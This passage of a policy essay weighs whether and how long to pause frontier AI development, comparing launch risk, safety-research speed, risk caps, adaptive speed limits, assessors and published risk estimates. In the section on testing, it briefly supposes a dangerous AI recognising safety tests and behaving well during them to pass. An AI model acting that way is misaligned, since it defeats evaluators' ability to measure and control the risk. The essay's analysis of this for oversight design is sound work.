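Some of the fourteen failures could result from campaigning alone. Warnings that prove premature might discredit later ones, companies might unite against safety advocates, and governments might conclude that AI is important enough to race for. But an unsuccessful campaign could also increase funding for safety research. These effects matter when deciding whether to campaign, but the harms count against a pause only if adopting it would make them worse.

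### Pauses that never end

A permanent pause would lose all the benefits of superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that a pause could become permanent through repeated delays, as when a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may find the immediate danger more vivid than the later benefits and delay again. Even decision-makers with consistent preferences could keep delaying if the people in charge were always young or healthy enough to prefer waiting.

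In 2023, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would keep open-ended restrictions on advanced AI for more than ten years after it would otherwise have arrived. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out, and temporary limits on human cloning also became lasting bans. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, so a permanent ban isn't inevitable. But Barnett expects a pause on AI to be harder to lift, because nobody can prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions. A growing overhang would give governments another reason to postpone the restart.

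Barnett also argues that a long pause would require increasingly intrusive enforcement. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more people could train dangerous AI, and a country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. He thinks a ban lasting more than a few decades might require something close to a global police state. He would accept even that to prevent a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he doesn't think the evidence for one is strong enough.

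The acceptable chance of a pause becoming permanent depends strongly on the launch risk. Suppose a permanent ban loses everything that a successful launch would gain, and a one-year pause removes a tenth of the launch risk. The pause is then worthwhile only if the extra chance of a permanent ban it creates is below 0.2 percent at a launch risk of 2 percent, 2.4 percent at 20 percent, and 29 percent at 80 percent (own calculations). These limits would be higher if life without superintelligence could still go well.

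This comparison depends on how much the short pause raises the chance of a permanent one, so Barnett's 10 to 50 percent can't be used in it directly. That estimate also includes restrictions that last for decades and then end, and restrictions that governments would impose even without an earlier short pause.

The best reply to Barnett is that people can end a long pause but can't undo extinction. With a launch risk of 20 percent and Binder's figures, a pause would have to last more than two centuries to be worse for humanity's survival than launching at once. On the person-affecting view, the limit is much shorter, about 22 years if 1 percent of existing people die each year (own calculation). A ten-year pause can therefore be far longer than ideal and still be better than no pause.

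Barnett's points about enforcement also weaken his case that a ban would last forever. If AI keeps getting cheaper and more profitable to build, pressure to lift or break the ban will keep growing. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent indefinite delay, but he is more worried about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad powers over timing. A tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, but it is also the best able to stop less careful rivals.

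The terms of a treaty could reduce this danger. Members could agree that the pause ends on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it, so those who want a longer pause have to argue for it. They could also agree in advance what evidence would justify a restart, and require companies to bring unused computing power back into use gradually. A fixed date is also risky, because one government could block renewal while the launch risk was high.

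## Setting a pause rule when the risk is uncertain

A law or treaty has to set the terms of a pause before anyone knows the launch risk or the rate of safety progress. Putting average estimates of both into the formulas sometimes gives exactly the right answer, but it can also make the benefit of a pause look several times larger than it is.

### When an average is enough

Suppose someone thinks the launch risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 38 percent, and is confident that a year of safety work removes a tenth of it. A one-year pause then removes either 0.2 or 3.8 percentage points. The average is 2 points, the same as if the risk were known to be 20 percent. When the length of the pause is fixed and r is known, only the average launch risk matters. This is true on the impersonal view and in Bostrom's models, even when people are risk-averse about how long they live.

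The shortcut fails if safety work is slow in the worlds where launch risk is high. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI is fairly easy to make safe and a 50 percent chance that it is very hard. The table shows what a five-year pause would achieve (own calculations).

| | Launch risk now | Safety progress rate, r | Launch risk after five years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 5 percent | 0.5 | 0.4 percent | 4.6 points |
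| Hard world | 80 percent | 0.02 | 72.4 percent | 7.6 points |
| True average | 42.5 percent | | 36.4 percent | 6.1 points |
| Calculated from average inputs | 42.5 percent | 0.26 | 11.6 percent | 30.9 points |

The averages describe a world with high risk and fairly fast research, but neither possible world has both. About 9 points of the error come from averaging the research speed, r, because fast research soon leaves little risk to remove. The other 15 come from ignoring that research is slower when the risk is high.

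The error can reverse the conclusion about whether to pause. In Bostrom's basic model, which assumes a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, an immediate launch gives people 805 more years of life on average. With average inputs, a five-year pause appears to raise this to 1,097 years, but the true figure is 790, so the pause does harm. At the actual death rate of 0.76 percent, the pause gives 862 years and is still worthwhile (own calculations). On the impersonal view, a gain of 6 percentage points easily outweighs five years of background risk at 0.1 percent a year.

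High risk and slow research plausibly go together, because a hard alignment problem would make a launch more dangerous and slow down research. But the risk might instead be high mainly because few people have worked on it, in which case early research could reduce it quickly. If research were fast in the 80 percent world and slow in the 5 percent world, the pause would remove 37 points, more than the averages suggest (own calculation). However, if the average is high because some experts think the problem is nearly unsolvable, it is weak support for a pause of a few years.

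### Letting test results decide

In this example, a five-year pause is the wrong length in both worlds, because at Bostrom's death rate the best delay is about two months in the easy world and almost 20 years in the hard one. Someone who knew which world they were in could give people 870 years on average. The best single delay for both worlds, about 1.3 years, gives only 811, barely better than launching at once (own calculations). Finding out how dangerous the system is would therefore help far more than choosing the best fixed date.

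Bostrom models this by adding safety tests to the pause that follows the completion of a system. At the start of the pause, the launch risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers it quickly at first and then more slowly, as in his earlier model. Developers test the system each time this work cuts the remaining risk by another 20 percent. The system's chance of failing a test equals its current launch risk, so a system with a 40 percent risk passes 60 percent of the time.

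After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities of the seven levels and either launches or waits. Bostrom computes the best policy by working backwards from the end of the period in steps of about 18 days.

At Bostrom's rates of progress, the first test comes after about two months and the second after about seven. The average estimate of launch risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work lowers it to 40 percent by the first test. Passing that test lowers the estimate to 24 percent, while failing raises it to 64 percent. After two passes it is 13 percent, close to the 12 percent break-even risk for that stage at the death rate he assumes. After two failures it is 56 percent, so waiting is clearly better (own calculations).

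Bostrom says these tests can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still improve the expected outcome in his model, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The gains look small in percentage terms, partly, he says, because the tests are infrequent and insensitive. Most of the delays are short, and systems that start out fairly safe typically launch within a year or two.

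A rule that responds to tests can't do worse than a fixed date if the tests are free and the decision-maker interprets them correctly, because the decision-maker can always ignore the results and keep to the fixed date. But the rule is harder to follow in practice, because people have to be willing to launch after good results and keep waiting after bad ones, even if a rival is close or investors are impatient. A company that would launch whatever the tests showed gains nothing from running them, and a regulator who would never accept a pass has in effect imposed a permanent ban.

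The tests also have to measure what they are supposed to measure. If a dangerous system recognised half of the tests it would otherwise fail, and behaved well in them, the first pass should lower the estimated risk to 34 percent, not 24 (own calculation). A decision-maker who didn't know about the deception would use the lower figure and launch too soon.

### A cap on monthly risk and a deadline

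Tests of a finished system come too late to control the danger during development. To limit that danger, a regulator could use the monthly risk cap proposed by the AI Futures Project, for example 1 percent for each company. The group would adjust the cap in response to evidence about what China is doing. But under a cap, development takes as long as safety requires, and governments also want to limit the delay so that a rival doesn't catch up.

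Gan asks when a regulator can promise both. His cap allows a total hazard of 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. His deadline lets no milestone in development arrive more than 12 months late. The answer depends on how productive safety research is compared with the rate he fitted to the AI Futures Project's example. He works backwards from the last and most dangerous model:

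1. Without any safety research, this model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month of use (own calculation). That is about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times.
2. At the fitted productivity, one halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30 months in total.

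Since 17.2 is 57 percent of 30, no rule can satisfy both promises if research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fit implies. Pausing earlier or later doesn't help, because companies can't produce the necessary knowledge any faster.

The true minimum is probably higher, since the calculation leaves no computing power for development. Gan therefore also looks for a plan that works. In it, companies use all their computing power for safety research for the first 12 months. Their computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then repeat their original development path with one eighth of the total instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late, and the hazard stays under the cap if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted rate. Nobody knows whether any rule would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

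At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. This loss seems modest only because AI services become much more valuable later in the scenario. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, and someone would have to pay for the companies' chips during that time.

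Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promises. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted rate, 7.5 months of pure safety research would be enough, customers would get 39 percent of computing power afterward, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent. But the plan relies on early research to protect later models. If half of the knowledge from that research lost its value during development, research would have to be more productive than the fitted rate.

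The promises are also easier to keep if the risk at full speed is lower. With the same cap and fitted rate of research, the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.35 if that risk is 25 percent, and to 0.21 if it is 10 percent (own calculations). A strict cap with a short deadline is therefore least dependable when the risk is high, which is when the cap is most needed.

A monthly cap also doesn't keep the total risk low by itself. If the hazard stayed at Gan's cap for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than with no cap. The total risk under his plan is much lower because the hazard is far below the cap for most of the period. To limit the total risk to 10 percent, a regulator would have to hold the average hazard to about 0.35 percent a month, or 0.12 percent for each of three companies (own calculations).

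### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have studied a related problem in which safety work doesn't reduce the danger, but society gradually learns how large it is. Whether delay is justified depends on how society learns and whether it can reverse a mistake.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply by waiting. A new technology may or may not have a disaster in store, and each year without one makes a disaster seem less likely. If it strikes, some of the industries using the technology can't switch back. An industry should adopt the technology only when:

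yearly gain from using it > μ × λ × η × lasting loss from being stuck with it

Here μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent, so the yearly gain has to exceed 0.5 percent of the lasting loss. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to 8.4 percent and the required gain is much smaller (own calculations). The best policy is to start with the industries where the least can go wrong and add others gradually. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

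In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a bright long-term future makes a few years' delay less important. This result holds only if the potential damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that harms show up only when people use the technology. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first is equal to the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it does damage of 4 if it turns out to be harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without any learning,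 society should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If people can learn from use and later withdraw the technology, they should adopt it at any chance below 39 percent, because a bad first period teaches them to stop. (These are own calculations from Gans's payoff equation. The threshold formula in his 2024 draft has a minus sign where that equation gives a plus.)

If adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes optimists more cautious and pessimists more willing to adopt AI. With the same numbers, someone who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent should at first adopt AI in 69 percent of the economy instead of all of it, and someone who puts it at 27 percent should adopt it in about 45 percent instead of none of it (own calculations).

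For misinformation, job losses and many kinds of misuse, Gans's assumptions seem closer to the truth, and they support letting people use AI and correcting what goes wrong. But nobody can learn from extinction after it happens. People can learn from warning signs in weaker systems, and they could keep doing so during a pause in frontier development that leaves existing models in use. His argument is therefore much stronger against a ban on deployment than against a pause in training.

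Acemoglu and Lensman's version of learning doesn't fit frontier AI perfectly either, because they study a single technology whose safety record builds up over time. Each new generation of models might behave differently from the last, in which case a clean record for today's models is little evidence that the next ones are safe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow both kinds of learning and ask how to regulate a company that knows more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks. They propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses what it has learned so far to work out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go further. Below the limit, the company pays no tax and may go as slowly as it likes. Delay is justified when the chance to stop after bad news is worth more than the benefits people give up by waiting.

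The limit works even if the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. If a company keen to take risks goes slower than the law allows, it probably has a good reason, such as private evidence of danger, and its caution benefits society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case. They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit is always worth keeping once it is in force. This matters for a pause because companies have a reason to wait out a rule that a government will predictably want to abandon.

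In their model, a pause is justified only when the regulator's own estimate of the danger calls for a limit at or near the current level. In hindsight, they consider the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause premature, because people have since learned a great deal from stronger models without significant harm. This experience is reasonable evidence about the models of 2023, but weaker evidence about systems that could do most AI research.

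### Who would measure the risk

A cap or speed limit works only as well as the risk estimate it relies on. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each company that an employee has. The assessors would estimate each company's risk over a specific future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

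The weights could easily decide the outcome. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 3 percent, their simple average is 1.2 percent and the company breaks a 1 percent cap, although two of the three put the risk well below it. Experience can't settle such disagreements quickly, because even if the true hazard were 5 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe would be 55 percent (own calculations).

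Assessors must also predict how a company will respond to unexpected events, such as a training run that produces a far more capable model than planned. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to have contingency plans and internal rules that make them follow those plans. It expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and warns that a hostile government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it dislikes. Monthly estimates may also miss slower dangers, such as a rival stealing a model, and give companies little reason to fund research whose benefits are years away.

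The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 covers audits, but it is voluntary. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would go further. Besides access, a risk cap needs a reliable way to turn what evaluators see into a probability, and someone with the authority to stop a company that exceeds the cap.

Until such a method exists, rules based on things that inspectors can observe are safer, even if less precise. Gan compares several rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. A 12-month pause near the start of the takeoff, with the capability researchers' computing power moved to safety research, lowers the risk of catastrophe by between 21 and 68 percentage points. The monthly cap lowers the risk by 74 points at best, but at worst it raises the risk by 24 points because it slows development when the models in use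 are already dangerous. Those results assume that regulators can measure the hazard perfectly. For the pause, inspectors would mainly have to check that companies had stopped capability research and were using the computing power for safety, which is still difficult.

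## Which risk levels favour a pause and which count against it

The table combines the break-even formulas for the impersonal and person-affecting views. Each entry is the launch risk above which a little more delay does more good than harm (own calculations).

| What counts | Safety work removes 2 percent of launch risk a year | 10 percent a year | 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only extinction, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year | 4.7 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.14 percent |
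| Existing people, at the actual death rate of 0.76 percent a year | 25 percent | 6 percent | 1 percent |
| Existing people, at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year | 54 percent | 19 percent | 3.4 percent |

The entry in the centre, for example, uses a death rate of m0 = 0.0076 before launch and m1 = 0.0007 after it, with r = 0.1054:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r) = 0.0069 / 0.1130 = 0.061

At a launch risk of 7 percent, a short pause helps, because a year of safety work removes about 0.74 percentage points of risk, while the delay does as much harm as adding 0.64 points. At 5 percent, the work removes 0.53 points and the delay does as much harm as adding 0.65, so pausing does more harm than good.

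Waiting does harm in every cell when the launch risk is below roughly 0.1 percent, but this limit depends on the background risk. Someone who trusts the superforecasters' lowest rate and cares only about extinction could favour a pause even at a launch risk of 0.1 percent.

When the launch risk is above roughly 54 percent, some delay helps in every cell of the table, provided that safety work removes at least 2 percent of the risk a year and the pause doesn't backfire. At a launch risk of 55 percent, with the slowest safety research and Bostrom's death rate, the best delay is only about 14 months (own calculation).

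Between these limits, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on people's values and the speed of safety research. Moving down the middle column raises the break-even risk about twentyfold, and moving along the top row lowers it about thirtyfold. Two people who agree that the launch risk is 10 percent can still disagree about a pause because one expects faster safety research.

The bottom row is the hardest to defend because it overstates the death rate and assumes that people live another 1,400 years after a successful launch. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the experts' median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 now. These forecasts don't refute Bostrom's assumption, since the experts may not have had superintelligence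 in mind, but his result depends heavily on it. If a launch added only ten years to the 40 that people have left in his model, his 19 percent would fall to 3.8 percent (own calculation).

The middle row's 6 percent could be too low for people who dislike waiting for a better life. It rises to about 16 percent with a 3 percent discount rate if life after launch is twice as good. The same panel expects a much smaller improvement in the near term, with average life satisfaction worldwide rising from 5.44 to only about 5.5 or 5.6 on a ten-point scale by 2040, however fast AI advances.

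### High risk without safety progress

If r is zero, a launch is as dangerous after a pause as before it. On the impersonal view, the break-even risk is b/b, or 100 percent. A launch with a 90 percent risk has a 10 percent chance of success today and a 9.9 percent chance after ten years of background risk (own calculation).

With Bostrom's death rate, the break-even risk at r = 0 is 97 percent, and launching beats never launching only below that same level. Because nothing improves with time, the comparison has the same result every year. Launching at once is therefore best if the risk is below 97 percent. If it is higher, it is best never to launch, which Bostrom mentions as an exception to his usual advice. Waiting for a while and then launching is not the best choice at any level of risk. At the actual death rate, even a short wait is better than an immediate launch only if the risk is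 above about 91 percent (own calculation).

A very high launch risk is a reason to avoid launching, but it is a reason for a temporary pause only if something improves during the pause. The improvement could be in security or international cooperation rather than safety research. When launch risk is high, a very small improvement is enough to justify a pause.

### Published estimates of the risk

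Published estimates of AI risk are rarely estimates of launch risk. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out that they differ in what counts as doom, what period they cover and what conditions they assume.

In a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The version that asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit, got a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median was 10 percent for one other version and 5 percent for the rest, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces a 2024 survey but gives no figure for this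 risk.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the most recent forecasts from a large panel, collected in May and June. The panel estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. The median expert put it at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an earlier exercise with 22 participants. The concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

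Some current and former AI company employees give higher figures, some of them over shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 percent, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

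The next table shows whether a one-year or ten-year pause would be worthwhile if each estimate is taken as the launch risk and safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. A one-year pause is worthwhile only if the launch risk is above 1.0 percent when only extinction counts, 6.4 percent at the actual death rate, and 19.6 percent at Bostrom's death rate. For a ten-year pause, the thresholds are 1.5, 9.8 and 29.5 percent (own calculations).

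| Estimate | Outcome and period | Only extinction counts | Existing people, actual death rate | Existing people, Bostrom's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical forecasters, 0.12 percent | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 2026 expert panel, slow progress, 2 percent | Over 10 percent of people die, by 2100 | Both | Neither | Neither |
| AI researchers, median, 5 percent | Extinction or disempowerment, no period | Both | Neither | Neither |
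| 2026 expert panel, rapid progress, 10 percent | Over 10 percent of people die, by 2100 | Both | One year; ten is a close call | Neither |
| AI researchers, mean, 16.2 percent | Extinction or disempowerment, no period | Both | Both | Neither |
| Concerned experts, 20 percent | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Both | Both | One year, barely |
| AI Futures Project's example, 75 percent | Irreversible AI takeover within 18 months | Both | Both | Both |
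| Yudkowsky and Soares, near certainty | Death of everyone if anyone builds superintelligence | Both | Both | Both |

If only extinction counts, a pause is worthwhile on every risk estimate except the sceptics', though at the researchers' median of 5 percent this depends on safety work being reasonably fast. If safety work removed only 2 percent of the risk each year, a 5 percent risk would just justify a one-year pause but not a ten-year one. If only the interests of existing people count, and they die at the actual death rate, a 5 percent risk would justify a one-year pause if safety work removed 13 percent of the risk a year, but not if it removed 10 percent (own calculations).

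The panel's 10 percent needs the most care because it is the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and the chance of extinction must be lower. This risk would still justify both pauses on the impersonal view if only a fifth of these catastrophes were extinctions. The value of a pause to existing people depends on the expected share who die, which could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. For them, the one-year pause is worthwhile at the actual death rate only if such catastrophes kill at least about 64 percent of people on average (own calculations). Half of the panel's 10 percent also falls after 2050, which fits badly with the assumption of a single launch.

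The panel's answers contain some indirect evidence about r. If slow progress amounted to a ten-year delay, the fall in risk from 10 to 2 percent would mean that each year of delay removed about 15 percent of the remaining risk. For a twenty-year delay, the figure would be about 8 percent (own calculations). The forecasters said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. But some of the difference must come from scenarios in which AI never becomes that capable, which a pause wouldn't bring about.

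The experts also put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent if progress is rapid. That leaves roughly 5 percent for causes other than AI, or about 0.07 percent a year (own calculation), which is close to the background risk in the first table. Most of these catastrophes would presumably leave survivors, so the background risk of extinction is probably lower.

Most of these estimates probably understate the risk without a pause. Researchers who answer a general question about AI risk may be counting on governments to step in, and some of the panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules in time. Williams's 70 percent avoids this problem because it assumes no regulation or slowdown. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the researchers' question, and the audience's mean answer was 50.5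 percent. This is weak evidence about the effect of the wording, because people who attend such an event are unusually worried.

Treating the whole risk as something the pause can change overstates the pause's value. If only 60 percent of a 10 percent risk comes from the next models of the developers who pause, the pause can affect only 6 percent, which is just below the threshold for a one-year pause at the actual death rate. Risk estimates are also far less precise than the thresholds. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

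In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China act to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the launch risk were 75 percent, as in the group's example, and safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that delay would raise humanity's chance of success from 25 to 73 percent (own calculation). The loss to existing people might also be smaller than one would estimate from death rates, since the plan includes very fast economic growth during the delay, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

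Yudkowsky and Soares also need safety progress to justify a temporary pause. If the launch risk is 99 percent and research removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, 81 percent remains after a decade (own calculation). With such numbers, their proposed open-ended ban makes more sense than a pause of fixed length. According to Bostrom, they nevertheless seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to manage the transition. In the model's terms, they expect r to be very low with today's researchers and higher with different ones. Their case for waiting then depends on whether such a team is possible and how soon it could start work, and a high estimate of AI risk doesn't establish either.

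### Two strong claims

Some supporters of a pause argue that anyone who puts the risk at 5 percent or more should prefer pausing to continuing, whatever reasonable numbers they use. In one version, superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70 percent chance if a pause delays it until 2100. The delay reduces the value of a good future by 1 percent. Pausing therefore has a value of 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.69, compared with 0.50 for continuing.

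On the impersonal view, this result is hard to overturn. A background risk of 0.1 percent a year lowers the value of pausing only to 0.65, and the risk would have to reach about 0.5 percent a year to make pausing and not pausing equally valuable. A future run by misaligned AI might also have some value, but with a background risk of 0.1 percent, it would have to be about two-thirds as good as a successful future to cancel the advantage of pausing (own calculations).

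But the argument assumes that the delay adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, and someone who puts the launch risk at 5 percent has only 5 points to gain. Even if safety work removed all of that risk by 2100, background risk over the 66 years would reduce the chance of success to about 94 percent, slightly below the 95 percent from launching at once (own calculation). At the same launch risk, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if safety work removed a tenth of the risk. The claim is reasonable for a short pause but fails for the 66-year pause in its example.

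It also assumes that future generations count. Even with the favourable 50 and 70 percent figures, the delay would benefit people now alive, on average, only if about two-thirds of them survived until 2100 (own calculation), but with today's lifespans most will be dead by then.

Another claim is that companies should accept at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from each new model. Critics object that even this means 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. As a rule for when to pause, it is stricter than any entry in the first table. If safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, then on the impersonal view a pause at a risk of 0.01 percent breaks even only if the background risk is about 0.001 percent a year. The rule therefore implies that waiting does almost no harm. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a pause that eliminated the 1 in 10,000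 risk would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about five weeks (own calculations).

If we count only existing people, a limit of 1 in 10,000 could be sensible for an ordinary new model but much too strict for the launch of superintelligence. A risk at that limit amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and ordinary deaths reach that number in less than five days. A superintelligence that soon prevented nearly all deaths would therefore make up for the risk quickly. Most new models will do far less, and even one that prevented 1 percent of deaths would save about 620,000 people a year and take more than 15 months to make up for 800,000 expected deaths (own calculation).

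A limit on the risk from each model also fails to cap the total risk. If companies released a hundred models that each carried a 1 in 10,000 risk, the total risk would be about 1 percent.

### What changes the verdict in a borderline case

Suppose the launch risk is 10 percent and a country is considering a one-year pause. In the next table, a gain of one point is as good as cutting today's launch risk by one percentage point without delaying the launch. The cases with a rival assume that the pause creates a 10 percent chance of losing the lead to a less careful developer, whose launch risk would be 5 percentage points higher (own calculations).

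| Case | Only extinction counts | Existing people, actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work removes 10 percent of the risk | +0.91 points | +0.38 points |
| Safety work removes only 2 percent | +0.11 points | −0.41 points |
| Safety work removes 10 percent, but the lead may be lost | +0.41 points | −0.11 points |
| Safety work removes 2 percent and the lead may be lost | −0.39 points | −0.91 points |
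| The same, with a launch risk of 20 percent | −0.18 points | −0.63 points |

For existing people, either problem alone makes the pause harmful. They benefit only if safety work removes more than about 6 percent of the launch risk during the year or, at the faster rate, if the chance of losing the lead is below about 8 percent. On the impersonal view, the pause is still beneficial with either problem alone, but not with both.

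If both problems remain, a pause isn't worthwhile even at double the launch risk. The risk would have to be above about 29 percent if only extinction counts, or about 43 percent if the pause is judged by its effect on existing people (own calculations). These thresholds assume that the rival adds 5 percentage points to the risk, whatever the starting level.

Ten percent may underestimate the chance of losing the lead if America pauses alone for a full year, because the AI Futures Project expects China to need about that long to catch up. A six-month pause would preserve part of the lead and, if America stayed ahead, still bring existing people a gain of about 0.2 points (own calculation). The AI Futures Project also notes that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That would make losing the lead less likely, but only if the government noticed the danger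 in time and was willing to end the pause early.
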